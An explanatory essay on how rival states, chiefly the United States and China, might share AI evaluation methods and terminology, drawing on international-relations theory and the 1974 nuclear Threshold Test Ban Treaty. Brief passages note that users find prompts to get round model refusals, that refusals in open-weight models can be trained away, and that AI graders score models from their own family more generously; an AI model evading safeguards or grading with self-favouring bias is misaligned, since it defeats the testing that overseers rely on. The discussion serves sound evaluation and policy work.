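# Common AI Evaluation Methods and Terminology Between Rival States

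## What is a shared measure of AI, and who is trying to build one?

A shared measure of artificial intelligence (AI) is a method, accepted by more than one party, for testing AI models and describing the results. Companies and governments now test the most capable models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, for skills such as programming and for dangers such as helping someone to make a weapon. They also make public claims based on those tests. People who hear such a claim from a rival state have little other evidence to judge it by. No common regulator checks it, and the two governments may use different tests or mean different things by the same words. Institutionalism, a school of thought in international relations, holds that even states with no reason to trust each other cooperate more easily when they share such information.

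### Two models that "passed"

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each announce that their country's newest model "passed its biological-weapons test". A pass on this kind of test normally means a low score, because the model could not give enough help to worry the testers. Both announcements may be honest. They could be based on the following tests, which are invented but typical.

| What a listener needs to know | Government A | Government B |
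|---|---|---|
| Model version | Public version, safeguards on | Internal version, safeguards removed |
| Tasks | 200 multiple-choice questions on virology | 40 laboratory procedures, written out in full |
| Tools allowed | None | Web search and a database of scientific papers |
| Attempts at each task | One | Ten, of which the best counts |
| Grader | An answer key | Three microbiologists |
| Pass mark | Below 60% | Below the average score of human experts |

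B's test is more thorough, because A's model may have extensive knowledge of viruses but refuse to share it. Users often find prompts that get round refusals, and if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, they can train the refusals away. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to defeat them. Ideally, under this standard, developers would test a model both with and without its safeguards.

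The phrase "biological-weapons test" also covers several kinds of study. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, classifies biological safety tests by method and by domain. One government may have used written questions while another ran an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and a comparison group has, say, only the internet. The format of a written test also matters, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and the model can pick it with a shrewd guess.

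A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Two testers could therefore correctly report scores of 20% and 89% for the same model.

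Tools and computing time can have a similar effect. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with results for an imaginary model. It averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task. When it also gets more computing resources and only the best of five answers counts, it averages 63.7%. In another of their examples, any score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skill. By that threshold, the imaginary model would pass under the first two sets of conditions and fail under the third. Even the failure would be uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval around the highest average runs from 58.9% to 68.5%.

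This kind of sampling error affects every comparison of scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% may not show that it is better. Grading adds further errors. Many testers now use a second AI model to mark the answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more generously. This bias could inflate scores if each country uses its own models to grade its own models.

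Government A cannot settle this by asking to see B's questions. ISED advises evaluators not to publish weapons-related test items, because a good set of questions and answers may serve as a guide to making a weapon. It would let evaluators share such items with carefully vetted recipients who need them, and otherwise have them describe how they built and checked the test. A rival government is unlikely to be among those recipients.

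### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as giving a model a hundred chemistry problems and marking its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The hundred chemistry problems and an answer key could serve as a benchmark, because testers can give the same problems to other models.

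An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for a test. It covers the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, grading and reporting. For the chemistry problems, it might allow the model a calculator and three attempts at each problem, and require two chemists to mark every answer independently.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, for example by rewording a question that the model misread. Testers who make too little effort will underestimate the model, but they can also overestimate it by adjusting their prompts to suit the questions used for the final score. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, suggests dividing the questions into separate sets. Testers use two to five questions for first experiments and typically 70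 to 80% for refining their methods. They keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score and do not look at them beforehand. Testers who want to know how a model performs in everyday use should elicit the performance that everyday users would get, rather than the model's best.

A risk taxonomy classifies and defines the kinds of harm that AI may cause. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks into malicious use (such as fraud), malfunctions (such as a system escaping human control) and systemic risks (such as disruption of the labour market).

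A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. A company might decide that once a model can guide a science graduate through producing a dangerous virus, it will release that model only behind stronger filters. The threshold describes an ability in the world, so if a pass mark on a particular test is used to check for it, somebody has to argue that a model scoring below the mark falls short of the threshold.

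Even specialists use these terms differently. NAAIMES calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes that others often call the set a "benchmark" and the exercise an "evaluation". It also notes that NIST, the US standards agency, calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

### Words, procedures and thresholds

Governments can agree on words, on procedures or on thresholds, and agreement on one of these does not bring the others with it.

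The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* provides shared words, but not shared tests or thresholds. In it, Bengio and colleagues define "benchmark", "evaluations" and "risk threshold" in a sentence each. Officials in Washington and Beijing could adopt all these definitions and still test their models differently and worry at different scores. The same term can also have different meanings. The report uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon could count as a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classifies it under malicious use. The glossary notes the difference in definitions, but a negotiator who had read only one of the two texts could easily miss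 it.

Laboratories can share a procedure without sharing terminology. Two laboratories that run the same test software with the same settings follow the same procedure, even if they call it different things. NAAIMES based its guidance on an American draft but does not use all of that draft's vocabulary. Procedures can also exist without thresholds. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard concerns only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a badly flawed test. Two governments could therefore follow both documents fully without agreeing on what score should alarm them.

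People can also agree on thresholds without agreeing on how to report the tests for them. McCaslin and colleagues see more consensus on capability thresholds for chemical and biological misuse than for many other dangers, yet they found no widely used standard for documenting the tests that would show whether a model had crossed one. Governments could also agree on a threshold without a common vocabulary. For example, they could cap the computing power used to train a model even if each had a different name for the danger it feared.

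For governments A and B, most rows in the table concern procedure. The pass mark concerns a threshold, and the word "passed" concerns vocabulary, because it can describe a model that lacks the knowledge or one that has it but refuses to give it.

### Who is working on common measures

Two national testing bodies do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI made agreements to evaluate models before release with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI has also drafted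 practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asks for comments on that draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement, published by NIST, gave its aim as "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The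 guidance on automated evaluation was the Network's first, and members completed it in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI, the coordinating institute, expects such agreement to make evaluations easier to compare, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also bring national interests to the work. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" along with sound measurement.

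The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluates AI models and works on technical standards. In July 2026, it launched an initiative at a United Nations summit in Geneva, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a call to organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. China and the Network's members have both invited others to build common tests, but in separate settings.

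Other bodies work more on terminology and standards than on testing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards and run a joint committee on AI whose participants include the national standards bodies of the United States and China. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China, has written a widely used definition of an AI system.

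Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a periodic review of the scientific evidence, after Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominators but not the United States, which declined to back this edition after backing the first. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton still helped write it, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

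Of these bodies, only ISO and IEC have official representation from both countries. The two governments also held direct talks on AI in 2026.

### Why these two countries, and why allies still matter

In AI, "rival states" mainly means the United States and China, because they have most of the capacity to build advanced models. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If either country rejected a common measure, it would leave out a large part of what it was supposed to cover. Both countries are also gathering partners. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals,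 had 24 signatories after its June summit.

Most of the practical experience with common tests nevertheless comes from allies, chiefly the members of the Network, who have run tests jointly. Their experience is relevant to rivals because it separates problems of measurement from problems of distrust, which are otherwise hard to tell apart. Friendly institutes can exchange code and test questions, and they have little reason to suspect each other of cheating. If they still get different scores from the same model, the cause is the measurement, and American and Chinese testers would have the same problem. Matching scores would show that a common test is at least technically possible, and that the remaining obstacles for Washington and Beijing are secrecy, suspicion and unwillingness to take part.

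## Why would common measures help states that distrust each other?

Two rival states may fear the same event, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to produce a virus. Each might accept limits on its own models if it could be confident that the other had accepted them too. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), and at greater length in *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane worked out the institutionalist explanation of why such bargains often fail and how institutions can help. He was writing about trade, money and oil, mostly among the United States, Western Europe and Japan, so his argument needs some adapting to fit American and Chinese tests of AI models.

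### How states miss agreements that both would want

Keohane accepts much of realism, the school of thought in which states pursue their own power and security because no world government protects them. The states in his theory are rational and selfish, and nobody can force them to keep a promise. He distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each government's policies already suit the others and nobody has to change anything. Cooperation starts when policies conflict and governments adjust them until each finds the other's policies helpful to its own goals. Rivals can therefore cooperate, but only if they have some interests in common.

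But common interests are often not enough, and Keohane explains why with a theorem from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes drying in a laundry's yard. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off than if the laundry had moved indoors. Coase argued that the owners will reach such a bargain without a government ordering it if the law is clear about who is liable, both sides have perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing.

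World politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane therefore argued that if bargains fail because the conditions are missing, states have a reason to build institutions that bring the conditions closer. He calls these institutions international regimes. He uses a definition that scholars had agreed at a conference, in which a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area. In the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, Keohane identifies the principle that their spread is dangerous and the norm that members should not contribute to it. Rules spell out duties in more detail, and procedures set out how members apply and change the rules.

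A regime for testing AI could have the same parts. Its principle might be that models able to guide people through making a biological weapon endanger every country. Its norm might be that governments should have such models tested before release. An evaluation protocol would be one of its rules, and members would need a procedure for replacing the protocol once more advanced models made it outdated.

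Keohane gives information the most weight of Coase's three conditions. His main example comes from the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Suppose that a good car is worth $10,000 and a bad one $4,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and they cannot rely on sellers' assurances because the seller of a bad car can also say that it is good. If half the cars are good, a cautious buyer will offer no more than $7,000. Owners of good cars will then keep them, even though many buyers would have paid $10,000 for a car they knew was good.

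When governments negotiate, each knows more than the other about its own plans, and the less informed side may turn down a fair agreement because it fears a trick. Keohane adds two related problems. An agreement can make a party less careful, as insurance does with some property owners, and a government may sincerely make a promise it later cannot keep. All three problems could arise with AI. A developer knows far more about its model than any foreign official does. A government might relax its own monitoring after hearing that a rival's models had passed their tests, or promise thorough testing without having the staff to make companies do it.

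Secrecy makes matters worse, including for the government that practises it. Keohane points out that open debate, and even the leaks American officials often complain about, let foreigners see whether a promise has real support. A closed government may be just as sincere but fail to convince its partners, who then discount whatever it offers. In AI, both countries have closed companies as well as closed ministries.

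### What Keohane claimed about standards

Keohane wrote that regimes help governments judge each other's reputations by providing "standards of behavior against which performance can be measured". Regimes also tie these standards to particular issues and provide forums where governments can make these judgements. Some regimes have an international organisation whose staff give all members roughly the same unbiased information.

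Here, "performance" means whether a government keeps its commitments. Keohane credits the idea to an anthropologist's account of stateless societies, where people learn whom to rely on by gossiping about how well their neighbours fulfil their roles. The rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) served a similar purpose. They generally prohibited discrimination between trading partners, so members could recognise a discriminatory tariff as a violation and adjust their opinion of the government that imposed it.

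Keohane does not discuss common units, test methods or data formats in the chapters that set out the theory. He comes closest in the earlier article, where he infers that regimes with highly regular procedures give their members more information, and that states should value them more for it. He thought this would partly offset governments' habit of writing vague rules to avoid a quarrel or keep their freedom of action.

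Shared AI tests are therefore a fairly natural extension of the theory. If a government promises not to allow the release of any model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent, other governments need a way to find out what its models can do before they can judge whether it has kept its word. When a promise concerns a technical fact, a standard of conduct is of little use without a way to measure that fact. The extension assumes that the measurement works, and a model's abilities cannot be read directly, as a GATT member could read a foreign tariff in a published schedule.

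Research on oil pollution at sea suggests that whether states comply with a treaty depends on the nature of its rules. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) summarises work by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell on three issues in the treaties against such pollution. New rules about the kinds of tanks that ships could use greatly affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged. Tanks are easier to check than discharges because an inspector can look at them in port, while a discharge in mid-ocean may have no witnesses. A treaty that regulates something observable gives its members usable data on who is complying.

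By the same reasoning, a duty to run a named protocol and report the score would produce better data than a duty to "prevent catastrophic misuse". Foreign officials could at least check whether the report existed and was complete. They would learn less about the danger than an inspector learns from seeing a tank, because a developer could follow the protocol exactly and still have a dangerous model.

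Collecting such data also takes some organisation. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) notes that some regimes only ask states to share information or refrain from certain actions, but most need at least a small administration to gather information, watch for violations or settle disputes. For AI tests, someone would have to store the confidential questions, answer queries about the protocol and keep it up to date.

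Starting to cooperate may be the hardest part. Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, drawing on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation between firms. In the model, firms can settle into either a high or a low level of communication and cooperation. Circumstances must improve much more to move firms from the low level to the high one than to keep them at the high one. Members of the Network already exchange methods and staff expertise, so they can add a new test fairly easily. American and Chinese testers would start much closer to the low level.

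### What a reported pass is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a common protocol could help. A government thinks its rival's newest model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, where "safe" means only that the model lacks the dangerous ability. It then hears that the model has passed a safety test. A safe model passes 95% of the time, because tests sometimes raise false alarms.

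The listener does not know which test the rival used. It might have been a demanding one, which a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, or an easy one, which dangerous and safe models both pass 95% of the time. If the listener thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival used the demanding test, a dangerous model's overall chance of passing is 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 95% = 70%.

In a group of 200 such models, half safe and half dangerous, 95 of the safe ones and 70 of the dangerous ones would pass. If the listener knows only that a model passed, the chance that it is safe is 95 out of 165, or about 58%, which is only slightly higher than the 50% chance before the announcement.

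If the two governments had agreed on the demanding test beforehand, only 20 of the dangerous models would pass. The chance that a passing model is safe would then be 95 out of 115, or about 83%. The models and the rival's honesty are unchanged, so the whole gain comes from the listener knowing what "passed" means. A government with a safe model gets credit for it, much as the owner of a good car would if buyers could inspect it.

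Lying removes most of this benefit. Suppose a state reports half of its dangerous models' failures as passes. Of 100 dangerous models, 20 pass and 80 fail, but the state reports 40 of the failures as passes, so the listener hears of 60 passes. Safe models then account for 95 of the 155 reported passes, so a reported pass means about a 61% chance that the model is safe. The table also shows other cases, and the results for a more suspicious listener who initially saw only a 20% chance that the model was safe.

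| Test and reporting | Dangerous models reported as passing, out of 100 | Belief in safety after a pass, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown test, honest reports | 70 | 58% | 25% |
| Agreed test, honest reports | 20 | 83% | 54% |
| Unknown test, half of failures reported as passes | 85 | 53% | 22% |
| Agreed test, half of failures reported as passes | 60 | 61% | 28% |
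| Agreed test, all failures reported as passes | 100 | 49% | 19% |

Standardisation removes the ambiguity from a claim, but the claim can still be false. When the rival lies at the same rate, the agreed test is still better than the unknown one, though its advantage for the even-handed listener shrinks from 25 percentage points to 8. When the rival reports every failure as a pass, the announcement is worthless.

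The way the rival conceals its failures matters. If it withholds half of them instead of reporting them as passes, a reported pass still implies an 83% chance that the model is safe, because no failures have been counted as passes. A missing report proves little, because governments with safe models also have reasons to withhold results, such as protecting commercial or military secrets. Requiring governments to announce each test before running it would make missing reports easier to notice.

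### Why a rival might lie

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, given that war is expensive. His question is closely related to how often a government should expect its rival to lie. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each side more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35.

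States can miss these bargains when they misjudge each other's strength or determination. Fearon argues that they can't solve this by simply telling each other the facts, because each also wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength in some situations and conceal it in others. In his formal model, one state can announce anything without penalty. If an announcement would persuade the other side to demand less, the state will make it whether or not it is true. The other side knows this, so it learns nothing from what the state announces.

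In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the Germans had expected one whether or not Russia meant it. Days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A government making claims about its AI could have reasons to mislead in either direction. It might exaggerate a model's safety to escape foreign pressure, understate its abilities to avoid spurring a rival to catch up, or overstate them to deter an attack. Other governments can't easily correct for the bias if they don't know which way it runs.

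Telling the truth can also weaken a state's position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more than Russia did about how much the Japanese army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have used this knowledge to get a better settlement. The Russians would not have believed a claim of strength without details, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A detailed report on an AI model could present a similar dilemma if it revealed to a rival the model's weaknesses or how testers had drawn out its best performance.

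Fearon's result, however, concerns announcements that states lose nothing by making, and he says the result changes if states deal with each other often enough, in similar circumstances, to build a reputation. Keohane has this situation in mind. In a long relationship covering many issues, a government that cheats on one can expect retaliation on others, so it gains less from deception.

A common protocol can strengthen this effect, because a precise claim is easier to disprove. Hardly anyone could refute the claim that a model "is safe", but if a government states that a given version solved fewer than 20% of an agreed set of tasks in ten attempts, anyone with access to that version can check. The rival has that access if the model is open-weight. For other models, outsiders would need access or inspections, which raise their own difficulties. Keohane quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling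 on how the United States could have convinced the Soviet Union in 1960 that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling wrote that it would not be enough "just to tell the truth", because there had to be some way of authenticating the facts.

Common measures are also useful when nobody is lying. Fearon mentions that analysts in different countries could have the same information and still disagree about what a new weapon would do, because the world is complicated. He sets this possibility aside, since perfectly rational analysts with the same information would reach the same conclusion. For AI, such disagreement may be a large part of the problem, since honest American and Chinese testers could easily disagree about the same model.

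Common tests help less with Fearon's second explanation for war, which is that two states may agree on the facts and still be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI. It concludes that they contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and considers the second more important. An agreed test of this year's model would not limit what either state does with the next one. Regular results could warn a state early that its rival was pulling ahead, but it is hard to know whether the warning would calm the weaker state or frighten it into acting first.

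### Realist doubts about gains and power

Many realists think institutionalists overlook a simpler obstacle, which is that a state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. This "relative gains" argument is associated above all with the political scientist Joseph Grieco. Suppose a common testing scheme would prevent accidents that would cost one country $10 billion a year and the other $6 billion. The second country might still stay out if it thought its rival would turn the extra $4 billion into military power.

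Keohane and Martin reply that the strength of this motive depends on circumstances. It matters less when technology favours defence over attack, because a richer rival is then not much more threatening. They also cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains rarely prevent cooperation when the total benefits are large or when more than two states are involved. They think institutions may help by showing each party how the gains are divided.

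This is only partly reassuring about AI. Advanced AI is closer to a contest between two states than to Snidal's more hopeful case, and people disagree about whether it will favour attackers or defenders. A common scale of ability would also show both governments exactly who was ahead, which the leading state might not want to reveal. The argument for cooperation is therefore strongest for dangers that would hurt both countries whichever was ahead, such as biological terrorism. Tests limited to those dangers would also reveal less about general military potential.

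In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) made the broadest realist objection, that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He argued that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. He saw NATO as essentially a product of the balance of power in Europe between the United States and the Soviet Union, and believed that this balance, rather than the alliance itself, kept the peace. On this view, Washington and Beijing would agree on AI tests only where they had already decided to cooperate, and the tests would add nothing.

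Keohane and Martin ask in return why governments spend so much money and effort on institutions that make no difference. They agree with Mearsheimer that power and interests shape institutions, and claim only that outcomes also depend on whether an institution exists. Realists often argue that states must plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. Keohane and Martin reply that preparing for the worst is expensive, so if better information would let a state prepare for something more likely, realists should value an institution that provides it, just as they value spies.

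I find no knockdown evidence on either side of this exchange in the early literature.

Haggard and Simmons complained in 1987 that few researchers had examined whether regimes influence states at all. By 1995, Keohane and Martin cited several studies that found an influence, but they admitted it was hard to isolate because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. Apart from the work on oil pollution, most of their examples concerned friendly states: NATO, the European Court of Justice, and the European sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War.

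Friendly states may have cooperated for reasons that rivals do not share. Haggard and Simmons suggest that much economic cooperation among the capitalist powers after 1945 was part of their common front against the Soviet Union. If so, the success of their trade and monetary regimes is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing could achieve. Arms control between the Cold War superpowers is a closer comparison.

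### Whose test should it be?

Even two honest governments that both wanted a common test could disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose the United States and China have each written a protocol. If both use the American one, the benefit is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China. If both use the Chinese one, the values are reversed, and if each keeps its own, neither gains anything. Both countries prefer either common protocol to none, so they disagree only about which one to use. Once they have settled on one, neither has a reason to abandon it, because it would lose the benefit by switching alone.

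Game theorists call the choice between protocols a coordination game. The states disagree over who gets the larger share of the benefit, and checking each other's reports would not help because nobody is hiding anything. Lying is a different problem, since a state with a dangerous model may gain from a false report even after it has signed an agreement, so its partners need ways to check.

Several features of an AI test could affect each state's share of the benefits. Developers who had already built their procedures around the chosen protocol would save money, and tasks written in English might suit American models better. Governments could also disagree about which dangers to test for first, or whose laboratories should run the tests. Similar rivalries arise in the bodies that write international technical standards.

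Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found that the main problem in international communications, including broadcasting, telephone networks and the allocation of radio frequencies, was distributional conflict rather than market failure. States disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, where any change that helped one state would hurt another. In Keohane's account, by contrast, states overlook agreements that would make everyone better off. Krasner explains the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. More information would not have ended these disputes, and it might have made the losers more aware of what they were losing.

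The two problems can also make each other worse, as Morrow showed in *Modeling the Forms of International Cooperation* (1994). If one protocol is better at catching dangerous models, and each country's scientists know something about this that the other's do not, they would have to pool their knowledge to find out which one it is. But if the Chinese delegation wants the Chinese protocol, it has a reason to keep quiet about that protocol's flaws, and the Americans have the same reason to keep quiet about the flaws in theirs. The governments could avoid the quarrel by letting one of them decide. In Morrow's model, this kind of leadership always offers a way to coordinate, but the follower withholds information that the leader could use against it. He concludes that an arrangement can deal successfully with the problem of distribution or the problem of information, "but not both".

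Keohane and Martin concede that early institutionalists paid too little attention to how gains are divided. They argue that disputes over this division make institutions more useful, because a respected organisation can draw attention to one option and give each state reason to expect the others to accept it. Keohane had also observed that states can trade concessions more easily when a regime covers several related issues. China might accept an American protocol for biological risks, for example, if the United States accepted a Chinese one for cyberattacks. Such trades are harder when different ministries handle the two issues, because one ministry has to accept a loss so that another can gain, and it will probably resist.

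Morrow cites Fearon's finding that states have more trouble agreeing on terms they expect to live with for a long time, since a poor bargain would hurt them for years. AI tests go out of date quickly, so the two governments could adopt a protocol for a year or two and then renegotiate it, which would make the first choice less important. Both would still need to expect further dealings after that, because a government that expects none has little reason to protect its reputation for honest reports.

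## Did agreed methods of measurement help earlier rivals?

On 3 July 1974, US President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the limit was about ten times the energy, or "yield", of the Hiroshima bomb. Although the two governments had agreed on a unit and a limit, they had not agreed on how to calculate a test's yield from the vibrations that reached instruments abroad, and for most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

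### Choosing 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to sign an agreement on long-range nuclear forces at their Moscow summit. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), neither government could settle its internal disagreements in time, so the leaders turned to a limit on nuclear tests to show that the summit had succeeded. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both sides wanted the treaty partly to strengthen détente, the easing of tension between them.

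The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely chose the highest because it interfered least with their weapons programme. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first. Their long quarrel over the limit is more surprising because it required them to give up fairly little.

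### From a seismogram to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results on a logarithmic scale to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield in kilotons)

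Analysts estimate the constants a and b from past explosions of known yield. American analysts had such data from their own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, but not from the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan.

The rock deep below the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the cold, old rock below Semipalatinsk transmits the wave strongly. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a larger signal at Semipalatinsk. American scientists had seen this problem in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

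Washington kept its official constants secret, but seismologists have since published others. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives these formulas, from work published in 1996:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log(yield)

Suppose stations around the world record a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1. With the Semipalatinsk formula, the logarithm of the yield is (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77 = 2.14, so the yield is about 139 kilotons and the test is lawful. With the Nevada formula, the logarithm is (6.1 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.59, so the yield is about 392 kilotons, more than two and a half times the limit.

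Analysts who lacked a formula for Semipalatinsk could subtract a correction from the magnitude and then use the Nevada formula. The size of this "bias correction" became the main technical issue. The table applies several corrections to a magnitude of 6.1.

| Method of conversion | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 392 |
| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.2 | 229 |
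| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.35 | 153 |
| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.4 | 134 |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 139 |

Changing the correction by 0.1 alters the estimate by about 30%. Two analysts who agreed about every seismogram could therefore disagree about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

### The charge of "likely" violations

Soon after the limit took effect in April 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the centre needed a bias correction. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987),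 in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and argued that the evidence had already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

An intelligence service may have good reason to be this cautious, since it doesn't want to miss a violation, but such caution is a poor basis for an accusation because it makes lawful tests near the limit look illegal. Ronald Reagan's administration nevertheless repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. By February 1987, it was reviewing its methods for estimating Soviet yields. Reagan acknowledged the review in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, but let the finding stand until the review was complete. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact.

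The accusers had another argument that did not depend on the correction. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose markedly about two years after the treaty took effect. If the Soviets had been testing up to the limit before the rise, they must have been exceeding it afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, examined this argument in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) and reported other possible explanations, including a Soviet decision to move larger tests to Semipalatinsk from an Arctic site. It also thought that a government with illegal tests to hide was unlikely to have offered to let Americans calibrate the site, because better calibration would expose past violations too.

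Officials also misused the margin of error. They usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. Random error is as likely to make an explosion look larger as smaller, so a government could not rely on it to hide cheating. Each further illegal test would also increase the chance that at least one would stand out.

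Measurement error will make some permitted tests look like violations. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates will be above it. In the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests appeared to exceed the limit by the same method. The Office concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

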